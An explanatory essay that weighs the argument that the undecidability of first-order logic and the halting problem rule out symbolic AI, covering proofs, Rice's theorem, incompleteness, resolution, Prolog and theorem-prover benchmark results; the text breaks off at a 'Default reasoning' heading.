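# Undecidability, the halting problem and the prospects of symbolic AI

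## Symbolic AI and the argument that undecidability rules it out

Symbolic AI is artificial intelligence that stores knowledge as expressions in a formal language and reasons by applying explicit rules to them. It dominated AI research for most of the second half of the twentieth century. Neural networks, which learn from data by adjusting the strengths of numerical connections, have since displaced it. One common explanation of its failure comes from mathematical logic. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can determine in every case whether one statement follows from others in the standard language of logic. A machine that reasons in logic therefore cannot always work out what follows from what it knows, and some people conclude that such a machine can never be generally intelligent, however well it is built. That conclusion requires several assumptions beyond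 the theorem.

### A small knowledge base

The computer scientist John McCarthy (1958), in *Programs with Common Sense*, made the first proposal for a program that would run on logic. People would improve this "advice taker" by telling it things, without rewriting its code. McCarthy's example has a person sitting at a desk at home who wants to get to the airport. Four sentences from it, lightly restated, make a small knowledge base, which is the usual name for a system's stock of stored sentences:

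| In English | In logic |
|---|---|
| I am at my desk. | at(I, desk) |
| The desk is at home. | at(desk, home) |
| Home is in the county. | at(home, county) |
| Whatever is at a place is also at any larger place around it. | for all x, y, z: if at(x, y) and at(y, z), then at(x, z) |

Substituting "I" for x, "desk" for y and "home" for z turns the last sentence into "if at(I, desk) and at(desk, home), then at(I, home)". Both conditions are already in the knowledge base, so the program adds at(I, home). In further rounds the program derives at(desk, county) and at(I, county), after which it can derive nothing new. McCarthy's full version has sixteen premises, some about where one can walk or drive, and ends in an instruction to walk from the desk to the car.

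In the published *Discussion of the Paper*, the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel objected that "at" is not transitive. If it means "near", A can be near B and B near C while A is far from C. McCarthy replied that "at" stood for the relation between a place and a sub-place. The program could not have settled the matter, because its rules work on the form of the sentences, and whoever writes the sentences is responsible for making sure they are true.

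The table uses first-order logic, the standard logic for reasoning about objects. It has names for objects, predicates such as "at" for their properties and relations, the connectives "and", "or", "not" and "if … then", and the quantifiers "for all" and "there exists", which range over objects. Propositional logic has no objects or quantifiers, so it would need sixty-four sentences to replace the fourth sentence, one for each way of filling x, y and z with the four names.

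A conclusion follows from some premises if it is true in every possible situation in which the premises are all true. There are infinitely many such situations, and no program can inspect them one by one, so a program looks for a proof, which is a finite chain of steps that each obey a rule. A reasoner is sound if it never gives a wrong answer, so a sound proof method proves only conclusions that follow from the premises. A proof method is complete if it finds a proof whenever the conclusion follows. Completeness does not guarantee an answer when the conclusion does not follow.

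A decision problem is an infinite family of yes-or-no questions, such as "does this conclusion follow from these premises?" for every choice of conclusion and premises. It is decidable if one algorithm stops with the right answer to every question in the family, and undecidable if no such algorithm exists. A single question is never undecidable in this sense, because either a program that prints "yes" or one that prints "no" answers it correctly, even if nobody knows which.

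With the knowledge base above, a program can write down all six "at" statements that follow, stop, and report that at(county, desk) is not among them. If we add the sentence "every place is at some further place", the same program derives a place around the county, then a place around that one, and never finishes. A cleverer program could handle this example, but Church and Turing proved that no program can handle every such example.

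### From theorem provers to neural networks

These limits were well established by the early 1940s, when engineers were building the first digital computers, according to Jeremy Avigad's *Is Mathematics Obsolete?* (2025). Symbolic AI began only in the 1950s, with programs such as the Logic Theorist, by Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw, which solved problems in propositional logic. Simon presented it at the Dartmouth workshop of 1956. Optimism in the 1960s gave way to disappointment in the 1970s, but expert systems, which encode a specialist's knowledge as rules, then revived the approach. One of the earliest, MYCIN (1974), diagnosed bacterial infections of the blood and, according to McCarthy's *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007), did better than practising doctors as long as its users respected its narrow scope. Japan's Fifth Generation project put large hopes in logic-based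 machines in the early 1980s, but scepticism had returned by the end of the decade. Even so, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, which Avigad counts as a symbolic system, beat the world champion in 1997. In the early 2010s, neural networks left symbolic systems far behind, according to Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* (2025).

The founders of symbolic AI knew from the start that first-order logic was undecidable. This counts against the simplest version of the story, in which the field discovered the problem partway through.

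### What would count as a return

People who ask whether symbolic AI can come back may mean any of three things, and undecidability bears on them very differently.

The most ambitious form of symbolic AI aims to produce general intelligence from hand-written logic. People write down what the machine should know about the world, and a general inference procedure draws conclusions from it. Avigad quotes three pioneers of neural networks, Yoshua Bengio, Yann LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, who describe this approach as "hand-designed rules of inference that operate on hand-designed symbolic expressions". Newell and Simon gave it its boldest defence in 1976. They hypothesised that a physical system that manipulates symbols has everything that general intelligent action requires, and that nothing can achieve it without such a system. *Symbolic AI* (Eiter, 2024) lists this hypothesis among the field's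 influential ideas.

A neurosymbolic system combines a neural network with explicit symbolic reasoning, search or checking. Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, which solves olympiad geometry problems, pairs a neural language model with a symbolic deduction engine. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus (2026) use the term for a family of designs that join learned pattern recognition to explicit reasoning. Some advocates also see these systems as a route to general intelligence, including Artur d'Avila Garcez (2025), who presents formal reasoning inside them as a way to make AI reliable and more general.

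In the most modest return of symbolic AI, neural models use symbolic tools. A language model handles most of the task and calls a solver or an interpreter when needed. The University of Virginia's *Neurosymbolic Reasoning* page describes its aim as giving language models "the ability to use formal reasoning tools". In one system of this kind, the Program-Aided Language model, a language model translates a question into Python code, the computer runs the code, and the model puts the result into ordinary language. The border between such tool use and neurosymbolic systems is blurred. Belle and Marcus count code interpreters inside language-model systems as neurosymbolic, though they leave open whether a Python interpreter counts in the same way as a dedicated logic solver. The relevance of the undecidability argument depends on how much of the system's thinking has to pass through the symbolic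 part.

### The argument, premise by premise

Set out in full, the argument that undecidability rules out symbolic AI has six steps:

1. A general symbolic AI must work out what follows from what it knows, in a language about as expressive as first-order logic.
2. No algorithm can decide this for every case.
3. So the system will sometimes err, give no answer or never stop.
4. Such failures matter enough to keep it from general intelligence.
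5. People, or neural networks, escape this limit.
6. So symbolic AI will not return as a route to general AI.

Published versions of the argument tend to state only some of the steps. In *The Relativity of AGI*, Angshul Majumdar (2026) considers defining artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to solve any problem. If the class of problems is broad enough, Majumdar writes, "the requirement collapses into uncomputability", because the class will contain undecidable problems. This is a clear recent statement of the worry, but it applies to every algorithmic system, including neural networks. It supports steps 2 and 3 and counts against step 5.

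*CoreThink* (2025), a paper proposing a reasoning layer for language models, criticizes symbolic AI in particular. It says that first-order logic "suffers from undecidability" and that this makes reasoning unmanageable on larger problems. This conflates undecidability with intractability. A problem is intractable if an algorithm for it exists but, in the worst case, needs time or memory that grows too fast with the size of the input. A problem is undecidable if no algorithm can solve it, however much time is allowed. *Why Pure Reasoning is Not Enough* (2026) distinguishes the two, citing the theorem of Church and Turing and then adding that even decidable parts of logic can require too much computation to be useful. This second objection is separate from undecidability and would still apply if every symbolic system used a decidable language.

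Nobody contests premise 2. Together with premise 1, it implies not only step 3 but also the stronger claim that every program fails on infinitely many questions. If a program failed on only finitely many, someone could add a list of the right answers to those questions, and the result would be the algorithm that cannot exist. However, "sometimes" in step 3 is ambiguous, because the theorem proves that such questions exist but does not show how often anyone will ask one.

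Premise 1 is weaker than it looks. McCarthy's advice taker did not have to settle everything that follows from its knowledge, only to deduce "a sufficiently wide class of immediate consequences". McCarthy warned against ever running the deduction routine on everything the program knew, because that would take too long. Any intelligence it had was to lie in the procedures that chose the premises. Bar-Hillel criticized this part of the proposal, asking how a machine with millions of stored facts would find the few that mattered. His objection is serious, but it would be equally serious if first-order logic were decidable.

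A designer can also choose a less expressive language. Vaishak Belle, in *On the relevance of logic for AI*, stresses that there are many logics and treats decidability as one of the properties that depend on which one is chosen. But Belle also warns against retreating to very limited languages, because general statements need something like first-order logic, and reasoning about time or other agents' beliefs needs more expressive logics. So defenders of logic give the premise some support, at least regarding what a general system should be able to state, but it does not follow that the system must be able to answer every question it can state.

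The argument depends mostly on premise 4, and whether that premise holds depends on the standard of success. Majumdar distinguishes a worst-case standard from a distributional one. Let Π(τ, A) be the score of system A on task τ. The worst-case standard requires Π(τ, A) ≥ θ for every task τ in the class, where θ is the pass mark. The distributional standard uses the average of Π(τ, A) over tasks drawn with the frequencies at which they come up. A system that scores 1 on 999 tasks and 0 on the thousandth has a worst-case score of 0 and, if all the tasks are equally common, an average of 0.999. Undecidability refutes any claim that a system is perfect by the worst-case standard. Its implications under the distributional standard can't be determined without specifying which tasks come up and how often. If the hard cases turned out to be common in ordinary reasoning, premise 4 would be well supported.

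Some evidence comes from verification, which means proving that hardware or software meets its specification. Eiter calls verification an "undecidable problem" but lists it among the advances of symbolic AI, with industrial users that include Amazon and Microsoft. Eiter attributes this success to exploiting the structure of the problems. The hardware successes are weaker evidence here than the software ones, because a chip has finitely many states and questions about it are decidable in principle. Checking programs is also a narrow task. Still, people regularly use automated reasoners for it, even though these reasoners must fail on infinitely many questions.

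McCarthy answered an older form of premise 5, which was directed against AI of any kind and held that computers must lack something people have, because people solve problems in undecidable domains all the time. He replied that people cannot guarantee to solve arbitrary problems in these domains either. A forum essay, *The Infinite Choice Barrier*, claims that algorithms compute decidable problems while "Humans decide non-computable ones - and may still be wrong". But a program that may be wrong can also answer every question, for example by always printing "no", so this does not distinguish people from computers. Another post, *Programming AGI is impossible*, uses the halting problem (whether a given program ever stops) to argue against all programmed general intelligence. It explicitly declines to favour carbon-based life, and it gives no reason to prefer neural networks. *Limitations on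 Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) derives halting-style limits for any AI system that meets its definitions of accurate and trusted, whatever the system's design. Human thought may still go beyond computation, but Rapaport (2022), in *Will AI Succeed?*, observes that no argument for this is as generally accepted as the proof about halting.

Even if the first five steps are correct, step 6 depends on which kind of return to symbolic AI it is meant to exclude. The argument best fits systems built from hand-written logic, because they have no other way to reason when an inference fails. In a neurosymbolic system, the neural part can continue after the symbolic part outputs "unknown". Similarly, if a language model calls a theorem prover and the prover exceeds its time limit, only that call fails.

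## The halting problem and the undecidability of logic

Premise 2 of the argument is a theorem about logic, but its easiest proof uses a question about computer programs. Some programs finish and others run forever. The halting problem is the decision problem of determining, for every program p and every input x, whether p eventually stops when a computer runs it on x. The definition sets no time limit and assumes a computer that never breaks down or runs out of memory.

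A decider for the halting problem would be a program that takes any p and x, outputs either "halts" or "never halts", and is always right. Running p on x is not enough, because it gives an answer only if p halts. This makes the halting problem semi-decidable, which means that an algorithm can confirm every "yes" but may run forever when the answer is "no". A monitoring program can easily detect some endless runs. If a computer returns to an earlier state, with the same next instruction and the same contents in memory, it will repeat the same loop forever. Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, point out that the difficulty lies in the runs that go on forever without repeating.

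One such program searches for positive whole numbers a, b, c and n, with n greater than 2, for which aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. It tries ever larger numbers, so it never repeats a state. For more than 350 years nobody knew whether such numbers existed. Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s, which established that they don't, so the program runs forever.

### The proof

Suppose that somebody has written a decider, and give it the name "halts". A program is a piece of text, so one program can take the text of another, or its own, as input. With the decider as a component, anyone can write the following program:

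```
contrary(p):
    if halts(p, p) outputs "halts":        run forever
    if halts(p, p) outputs "never halts":  stop
```

The program contrary takes the text of a program p, uses the supposed decider to predict whether p halts when given its own text, and then does the opposite. When contrary is given its own text, it runs forever if the decider outputs "halts" and stops if the decider outputs "never halts". The decider is wrong in both cases, and it has to output one or the other, so no such decider exists. The proof assumes nothing about how the decider works, so it applies to any program anyone could propose.

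The construction also produces a definite counterexample for each proposal. Take a crude one: simulate p on x for 1,000 steps, output "halts" if p has stopped by then, and otherwise output "never halts". This program is right about everything that stops within 1,000 steps and about everything that never stops. Put it inside contrary, name the result contrary-1000, and run that on its own text:

1. Contrary-1000 calls the 1,000-step decider on itself.
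2. The decider starts to simulate contrary-1000. The simulated copy also begins by calling the decider, which starts a simulation inside the simulation.
3. Simulating a step takes at least one step, so the copy needs more than 1,000 steps to get through its own simulation. It is still busy when the limit arrives.
4. The decider outputs "never halts".
5. Contrary-1000 stops.

So contrary-1000 halts after more than 1,000 steps, and the decider is wrong about it. Raising the limit far enough corrects this error, but the new decider has its own contrary program, which runs even longer.

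The designer could instead let the program output "unknown". A partial decider outputs "yes", "no" or "unknown", and its "yes" and "no" answers are always correct. Suppose we build contrary around a partial decider and make it stop on either "no" or "unknown". Both "yes" and "no" would be wrong, so the partial decider has to output "unknown", and contrary then stops. The partial decider has failed to identify a program that halts, but it has not given a wrong answer. By the theorem, every program for deciding halting fails on some inputs. Its designer can still choose whether it fails by giving a wrong answer, giving no answer or never stopping, so a symbolic system that must never be wrong is still possible.

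### From Hilbert's question to the halting problem

Church and Turing were answering a question about logic from 1928, when David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann asked for a procedure that decides, in finitely many operations, whether a given logical formula is universally valid. A formula is universally valid if it is true whatever its predicates stand for and whatever objects it is about. Logicians call this question the *Entscheidungsproblem*, German for "decision problem". Such a procedure would also decide whether a conclusion follows from a finite list of premises, because it follows exactly when the formula "if all the premises, then the conclusion" is valid.

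*The Rise and Fall of the Entscheidungsproblem*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reports that the logician Heinrich Behmann compared such a procedure in 1921 to a philosophers' stone, with which mathematicians could solve every problem or leave the proving of theorems to labourers. G. H. Hardy told an audience in Cambridge in 1928 that he expected no such procedure to exist and thought this fortunate, because having one would end the work of mathematicians. John von Neumann also suspected that there was none, but admitted that he had no idea how to prove it.

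Proving that no procedure can solve a problem requires a definition that covers every possible procedure. Church and Turing each supplied one in 1936. Church's used the lambda calculus, a notation for defining and applying functions. In *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, Turing (1936) based his on a person calculating on squared paper. The person has finitely many states of mind, can take in only a limited number of symbols at a glance, and makes complicated changes one symbol at a time. A Turing machine works in the same way, using a finite table of rules and an endless tape divided into squares. Turing also described a universal machine, which can carry out the work of any other machine when given that machine's description on its tape.

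The step from "no Turing machine can do it" to "no algorithm can do it" depends on the Church–Turing thesis. A common version, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis*, is that a Turing machine can carry out every effective computation. Nobody can prove this in the ordinary way, because "effective" is an informal notion. The main evidence is that very different definitions of computability agree. Turing sketched a proof that his machines and Church's calculus compute the same things, and Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, adds Conway's Game of Life and programming languages such as Python and C to the list.

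Turing's paper does not contain the halting theorem, or even the word "halt", though textbooks usually credit him with the theorem. His machines are meant to run forever, printing the binary digits of a number. He first proved that no machine can determine in every case whether a given machine will print infinitely many digits. From this he derived that no machine can determine in every case whether a given machine will ever print the symbol 0, which later authors named the printing problem. This problem is easy to convert into the halting problem by changing the program so that it stops only when it would have printed 0. The reverse conversion makes the program print a special symbol just before it stops.

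Stephen Kleene stated and proved the halting theorem in a 1952 textbook, using the self-referential argument that is now standard. The name comes from Martin Davis, whose book *Computability and Unsolvability* appeared in 1958. According to Lucas (2021), in *The origins of the halting problem*, Davis thought he had probably first used the name in lectures in 1952. In 1965 Christopher Strachey presented the theorem in *The Computer Journal* as a claim about programs in CPL, a predecessor of C, and several readers wrote in to disagree, according to a blog post by egdaylight. Lucas considers it wrong to credit Turing with the theorem, because a machine can print without halting and halt without printing. Hamkins and Nenu think it fair to say that Turing "essentially proved" it, since converting his result takes no new idea. They disagree only about credit, because both sides accept that a solution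 to either the printing problem or the halting problem would yield a solution to the other.

### From programs to logic

First-order logic can describe a run of a program as a chain of steps that each follow a rule. The program in the table below has three lines and one counter, which holds a whole number. It stops if the counter starts at an even number and runs forever if the counter starts at an odd one. In the right-hand column, next(n) stands for the number after n, line1(n) means the run reaches line 1 with n in the counter, and "stopped" means the program stops.

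| Program | In logic |
|---|---|
| Start on line 1 with 2 in the counter. | line1(next(next(0))) |
| Line 1: if the counter is 0, stop; | if line1(0), then stopped |
| otherwise subtract 1 and go to line 2. | for all n: if line1(next(n)), then line2(n) |
| Line 2: if the counter is 0, go to line 3; | if line2(0), then line3(0) |
| otherwise subtract 1 and go to line 1. | for all n: if line2(next(n)), then line1(n) |
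| Line 3: add 1 and go to line 3 again. | for all n: if line3(n), then line3(next(n)) |

With ordinary numerals, the first sentence is line1(2). From it, the premises let us derive line2(1), then line1(0), and then "stopped". Each step of the proof matches a step of the run.

If the counter starts at 3, the derivation goes through line2(2), line1(1) and line2(0) to line3(0), then continues with line3(1), line3(2) and so on without end. "Stopped" never appears. It also does not follow from the premises, because under the intended meanings of the predicates, all six premises are true of the program and its run, while "stopped" is false.

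Both halves of this reasoning work for any program of this kind. If the program stops, its run provides a proof of "stopped". If it does not stop, the intended meanings provide a situation in which the premises are true and "stopped" is false. One counter is too few for general computation, but Marvin Minsky later showed that programs with two counters can imitate any Turing machine, and the second counter only adds a second place to each predicate. If there were a decider for logical consequence, we could use it to decide whether any program halts, by translating the program into sentences like these and checking whether "stopped" follows. The halting problem has no decider, so there is no decider for logical consequence.

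The sentences in the table are simple facts and if-then rules, much like those in McCarthy's airport example. The important addition is "next", which provides an endless supply of objects, whereas the airport example had four. Undecidability can therefore arise without exotic logical constructions that a careful designer would avoid anyway. However, the hard questions in this proof encode questions about programs. The proof gives no reason to think that people who write down facts about airports, diseases or contracts will produce such a question by accident, and premise 4 depends on whether they will.

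Turing's own translation is longer because it has to describe a tape. Its predicates express which symbol is on a given square, which square the machine is scanning and which state the machine is in at a given stage. For each machine M, Turing constructed a formula, Un(M), stating that the starting position and rules of M imply that 0 appears somewhere on the tape. He then proved, in two lemmas, that Un(M) is provable if and only if M prints 0 at some stage. A decider for provability would therefore solve the printing problem. Hilbert and Ackermann had asked about validity rather than provability. Turing's proof answered their question as well, because Kurt Gödel had shown in his 1929 dissertation that every valid formula of first-order logic is provable.

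### Rice's theorem

Henry Gordon Rice generalised the undecidability of halting to nearly every question about what a program does. Rice's theorem applies to any property that depends only on which output, if any, a program gives for each input, provided that some programs have the property and others lack it. No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has such a property.

Bédard uses the example of deciding whether a program outputs n + 1 for every input n. Suppose an algorithm could decide this for every program, and we want to know whether some program p halts on an input x. We write a new program r that, on input n, first runs p on x and then outputs n + 1 when p finishes. If p halts on x, r adds one to every input; otherwise, r never outputs anything. Applying the algorithm to r would therefore decide whether p halts on x.

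The same proof works for other properties if we replace "output n + 1" with the instructions of any program that has the property. This assumes that a program with no output lacks the property. If such a program has the property, we apply the proof to the opposite property instead.

Rice's theorem covers many questions that arise in software verification. It does not cover questions about a program's text, such as whether it contains a certain instruction, or about a limited part of its run, such as whether it stops on a given input within 1,000 steps. An algorithm can answer those by reading the program or running it. The theorem is also about arbitrary programs, including ones like r that somebody built to be obscure. A programmer who writes a program to add one can usually prove easily that it does.

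### What these theorems leave open

As with any decision problem, each single halting question has an answer that some program prints. Turing considered the infinite sequence of digits that records, for each machine in a numbered list, whether it prints infinitely many digits. He wrote that any given number of these digits might be calculable, "but not by a uniform process", and that after a while one would need an essentially new method to get further. For example, proving that a search for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem never halts took mathematics that did not exist when Fermat posed the problem. Zhang (2026) makes the same distinction for present-day AI in *What AI Cannot Solve*, explaining that the limits concern guarantees across all inputs, or within one fixed proof system, and do not make each individual case unsolvable.

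Every decider fails on some program, but it doesn't follow that some program defeats every decider, just as every whole number has a larger one but no whole number is larger than all the others. Which program defeats a decider depends on the decider. Contrary-1000 defeats the 1,000-step decider but not one with a high enough limit. No program defeats them all, because for any program and input, either the decider that always outputs "halts" or the one that always outputs "never halts" is right. So there is no fixed set of questions that no symbolic system can answer.

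However, no program can list reliable partial deciders that together give a definite answer to every halting question, because running them side by side until one gave a definite answer would decide the halting problem. Anyone who keeps extending a reasoning system will therefore always have to find some of the extensions, or check that they are reliable, without an infallible general method.

The theorem also depends on unlimited memory. A computer with k bits of memory, counting everything that can change inside it, has at most 2ᵏ possible states. If it receives nothing from outside and has not stopped after 2ᵏ steps, it must have repeated a state and will never stop. Halting is therefore decidable for such a machine, by running it for 2ᵏ steps and checking whether it has stopped. For 300 bits, this means about 2 × 10⁹⁰ steps, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.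 For a million bits, a tiny memory by current standards, the number of steps has 301,030 digits.

For a closed machine of fixed size, the obstacle to deciding whether a program halts is the time and memory required, not logical impossibility. Every computer ever built has finite memory, so an argument that such a computer must fail at some task needs premises about time and memory as well as the halting theorem. The theorem remains useful because people usually want to know whether a program halts on any machine with enough memory, not whether it would exhaust one particular machine's memory.

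### Gödel's incompleteness theorem

People often confuse undecidability with Gödel's earlier incompleteness theorem. A formal theory consists of axioms and everything that follows logically from them. It is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. Gödel published his theorem in 1931, and Barkley Rosser strengthened it in 1936 to cover every consistent theory that contains basic arithmetic and whose axioms a program can list. Each such theory has sentences that it can neither prove nor refute.

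A slightly weaker version, which Bédard calls "Incompleteness à la Turing", follows from the halting theorem. Take a theory that can express "p halts on x" and "p never halts on x" for every p and x, and that proves only true statements about halting. A program can list all the theorems of the theory. If the theory proved one of the two statements for every p and x, we could decide the halting problem by waiting for the right theorem to appear. This is impossible, so for some p and x the theory proves neither.

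The contrary program provides an example of a true sentence that the theory does not prove. In this version, the program uses a would-be decider that searches the theorems for one that settles whether p halts on its own text. The contrary program is then run on its own text. If it found a theorem stating that it halts, it would run forever, and the theorem would be false. If it found a theorem stating that it never halts, it would halt, and that theorem would be false too. The theory proves nothing false about halting, so neither theorem exists and the search never ends. "This program never halts on its own text" is therefore true but unproved. Adding this sentence as an axiom gives a stronger theory, but the same method produces a new contrary program for that theory. Some philosophers have inferred from examples of this kind that human minds can do more than any machine.

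Rosser's version needs a weaker assumption. A consistent theory can still prove, falsely, that some program halts. Rosser's argument produces an unsettled sentence even for such a theory, while the argument from the halting theorem may not.

Undecidability differs from incompleteness in that it concerns an infinite family of questions and every possible algorithm, rather than particular sentences and a particular theory. Turing wrote that his result was "quite different from the well-known results of Gödel", and observed that if every formula or its negation had been provable, a machine listing the provable formulas would have been a decision procedure. The results are still closely connected, because Gödel's 1931 theorem was already enough to show that first-order logic is undecidable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nobody pointed this out until Davis did in 1965.

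Incompleteness does not contradict the completeness of proof methods for first-order logic, because completeness guarantees proofs only of what follows from the axioms. When a theory leaves a sentence unsettled, neither the sentence nor its negation follows from the axioms, so no search can find a proof of either, though different axioms may settle the question. In a letter of around 1940 to the mathematician Max Newman, Turing rejected the idea of tying mathematics to one fixed proof-checking machine. He wrote that different machines allow different sets of proofs, and that by choosing a suitable machine we can bring what is provable closer to what is true.

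## What a program that searches for proofs can and cannot do

No program can decide logical consequence, but a simple one can confirm every case in which a conclusion follows from its premises. Gödel's completeness theorem guarantees that such a conclusion has a finite proof, which a program can check line by line. The program can therefore go through all possible texts, shortest first, and stop when it reaches a proof of the conclusion. This makes logical consequence semi-decidable, like the halting problem.

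If the conclusion does not follow, there is no proof to find and the program never stops. Also searching for a proof of the conclusion's negation helps only if the negation follows. McCarthy's four airport sentences imply neither "the car is at home" nor "the car is not at home", so both searches would go on forever. No other method can confirm every case in which a conclusion does not follow. If one could, we could run it alongside the proof search, and one of the two would always stop. Together they would decide logical consequence, which is impossible.

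Going through all texts is hopeless in practice. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are about 10³⁴ texts that are just 20 symbols long. Practical provers instead start from the premises or the conclusion and take only steps that the rules allow.

### Resolution

In 1965 John Alan Robinson published resolution, a method that suits computers because it needs essentially one rule. To prove a conclusion by contradiction, the program adds its negation to the premises and rewrites everything as clauses, which are lists of alternatives joined by "or". For example, "if A, then B" becomes "not A or B". The resolution rule takes two clauses, one containing a statement and the other its negation, and joins whatever else they contain. From "A or B" and "not A or C" it derives "B or C". If neither clause contains anything else, the two contradict each other. The premises then cannot all be true while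 the conclusion is false, so the conclusion follows.

Here is a resolution proof that McCarthy's traveller is at home:

| Step | Clause | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | at(I, desk) | premise |
| 2 | at(desk, home) | premise |
| 3 | not at(x, y) or not at(y, z) or at(x, z) | premise |
| 4 | not at(I, home) | negated conclusion |
| 5 | not at(I, y) or not at(y, home) | 3 and 4, with x = I and z = home |
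| 6 | not at(desk, home) | 1 and 5, with y = desk |
| 7 | nothing left: contradiction | 2 and 6 |

In step 5 the program fills in x and z, because at(x, z) has to match at(I, home), but it leaves y without a value until clause 1 supplies one. Unification means finding the least specific values that make two expressions match. Earlier programs replaced all the variables with names first and then tested the results, most of which were useless.

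Robinson proved that resolution can always reach a contradiction if the conclusion follows. To be sure of finding it, the program must eventually take every available step and must merge alternatives within a clause when they can be made identical. If the conclusion does not follow, the program may run out of new clauses, which proves that it does not follow, or it may go on producing them forever.

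### Searches that never end

p(0) does not follow from a knowledge base whose only rule is "for all x: if p(next(x)), then p(x)", because if p holds of nothing, the rule is true and p(0) is false.

A backward search starts from the question. To prove p(0), it must prove p(next(0)), which requires proving p(next(next(0))), and so on without end. A forward search starts from the facts and applies the rules to them. This knowledge base contains no facts, so the forward search stops at once and correctly reports that p(0) does not follow.

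Backward search works better on other knowledge bases. Given the fact r(0) and the rule "for all x: if r(x), then r(next(x))", a forward search derives r(next(0)), r(next(next(0))) and so on forever. A backward search for q(0) finds nothing that could yield it and stops. If one knowledge base contains both the rule about p and the two sentences about r, both searches run forever when the question is again whether p(0) follows.

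A different kind of program, called a finite model finder, can settle this case by looking for a finite situation in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false. It tries situations with one object, then two, then three. Here one object is enough, with next(0) equal to 0, r true of 0 and p false of 0. The model finder fails when every suitable situation is infinite. For example, if we add the premises that next(x) is never 0 and that different objects have different successors, no finite situation makes all the premises true, and the model finder runs forever too.

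A designer could write another program for this case, perhaps one that detects that statements about p can be derived only from other statements about p. But by the theorem of Church and Turing, any sound program will fail to confirm the answer "no" in some cases where it is correct, however many methods the program combines.

A badly ordered search can also miss a proof that exists. Prolog, a programming language from the early 1970s based on logic, searches backward and depth-first. It tries rules and facts in the order in which the programmer wrote them, and follows the first that applies as far as it leads before trying the next. Suppose the first line of a program is the rule about p and the second line is the fact p(0). When asked to prove p(0), Prolog applies the rule, then applies it again to p(next(0)), and continues this way forever, so it never reaches the fact on the second line.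 Swapping the two lines solves the problem.

A breadth-first search, which considers all one-step proofs, then all two-step proofs, and so on, cannot miss a proof in this way. But it must keep every unfinished attempt in memory, and with ten options at each step there are a million of them after six steps. Repeating a depth-first search with a limit of one step, then two, then three, and so on also finds every proof and needs much less memory, but it redoes the shorter searches each time.

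Prolog can run forever even on McCarthy's four sentences. To check whether the county is at the desk, it looks for a matching fact, finds none, and turns to the rule, which requires some y with at(county, y). No fact matches that either, so it applies the rule again and arrives at the same question. A forward search, as shown earlier, stops and returns "no". Undecidability doesn't cause this failure, since the knowledge base has only four names and every question about it is decidable. Some versions of Prolog avoid such loops by recording the questions they are already working on.

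### Time limits and competition results

A proof search with a time limit is a partial decider. If the time runs out, the program outputs "unknown", whether there is no proof or the proof would have taken longer to find. No formula can give a limit that is always long enough. If we could calculate, from the size of a question, how many steps a search needs to find any existing proof, we could stop the search at that point and answer "no". That would make logical consequence decidable, which it is not.

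Provers usually divide the available time among many strategies, so that one can succeed where another fails. According to an entry on the website of TPTP, a library of test problems for theorem provers, the prover E once divided its time into five unequal slices and chose a strategy for each. The first strategy had solved the most problems of a similar kind, and each later one had done best on the problems that the earlier ones missed. In a run log from TPTP (2026), the prover Vampire started more than thirty strategies in the first ten seconds. Two ended with the message "Refutation not found, incomplete strategy". They had no steps left to try, but they were not guaranteed to find every proof, so Vampire could not conclude that no proof existed and continued with other strategies.

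That run was part of CASC, the annual world championship for fully automatic provers, and had a limit of 180 seconds. Twenty-three systems took part in the latest competition, held in Lisbon on 27 July 2026, according to Sutcliffe (2026), in *Proceedings of the 13th IJCAR ATP System Competition (CASC-J13)*. Vampire won every division for the second year in a row, as TU Wien Informatics' *World Champions in Trustworthy Software & AI* (2026) reports. The score table that TPTP published for the 2025 competition includes these results for first-order theorems:

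| Prover | Solved, out of 500 | Average time per solved problem |
|---|---|---|
| Vampire 5.0 | 455 | 6.6 seconds |
| iProver 3.9.3 | 367 | 28.6 seconds |
| E 3.3.0 | 364 | 19.2 seconds |
| Prover9, an old version kept as a benchmark | 119 | 32.3 seconds |

These scores are better for ranking provers than for estimating how many logical questions they can answer. The organisers prefer problems of medium difficulty and leave out those that no known system has solved. Every problem in this division also has a proof, so the correct answer is never "no". To check soundness, the organisers give the provers some non-theorems before the competition, and a prover that reports a proof of one must be repaired or withdrawn.

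All 500 problems have proofs that a complete search would eventually find, so undecidability does not explain why Vampire failed on 45 of them. *Teaching Vampire New Tricks* (Chvalovský, Suda and Urban, 2026) reports a larger test where the same is true. With about 12 seconds per problem, Vampire's default strategy proved 8,511 of 15,500 theorems. When a neural network chose which clauses to work on next, the number rose to 10,864. Changing the order of the search therefore reduced the failures by about a third. More time alone would probably have helped less because, as Sutcliffe notes, provers find most of their proofs quickly and very few slowly.

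Provers can also confirm many "no" answers. In the 2025 competition, Vampire solved 110 of 150 problems in which the conclusion did not follow, taking 1.3 seconds on average. The Equational Theories Project was a much larger test, in which mathematicians worked out which of 4,694 simple equations imply which others. For example, x·y = y·x does not imply (x·y)·z = x·(y·z). The game of rock, paper, scissors is a counterexample with three objects, where x·y is the winner between x and y. Swapping x and y does not change the winner, but (rock·paper)·scissors is scissors, while rock·(paper·scissors) is rock.

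Whether one equation implies another is undecidable in general. Even so, Vampire proved 8,173,585 implications and refuted 13,854,295, according to *Experimental Results for Vampire on the Equational Theories Project* (2025). Its finite model finder produced all but 814 of the refutations. Vampire left only 1,062 of the project's roughly 22 million implications unsettled. All of these are false, so it had proved every true implication. However, the equations are short, and a knowledge base about the everyday world would be far larger and less uniform.

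### Default reasoning

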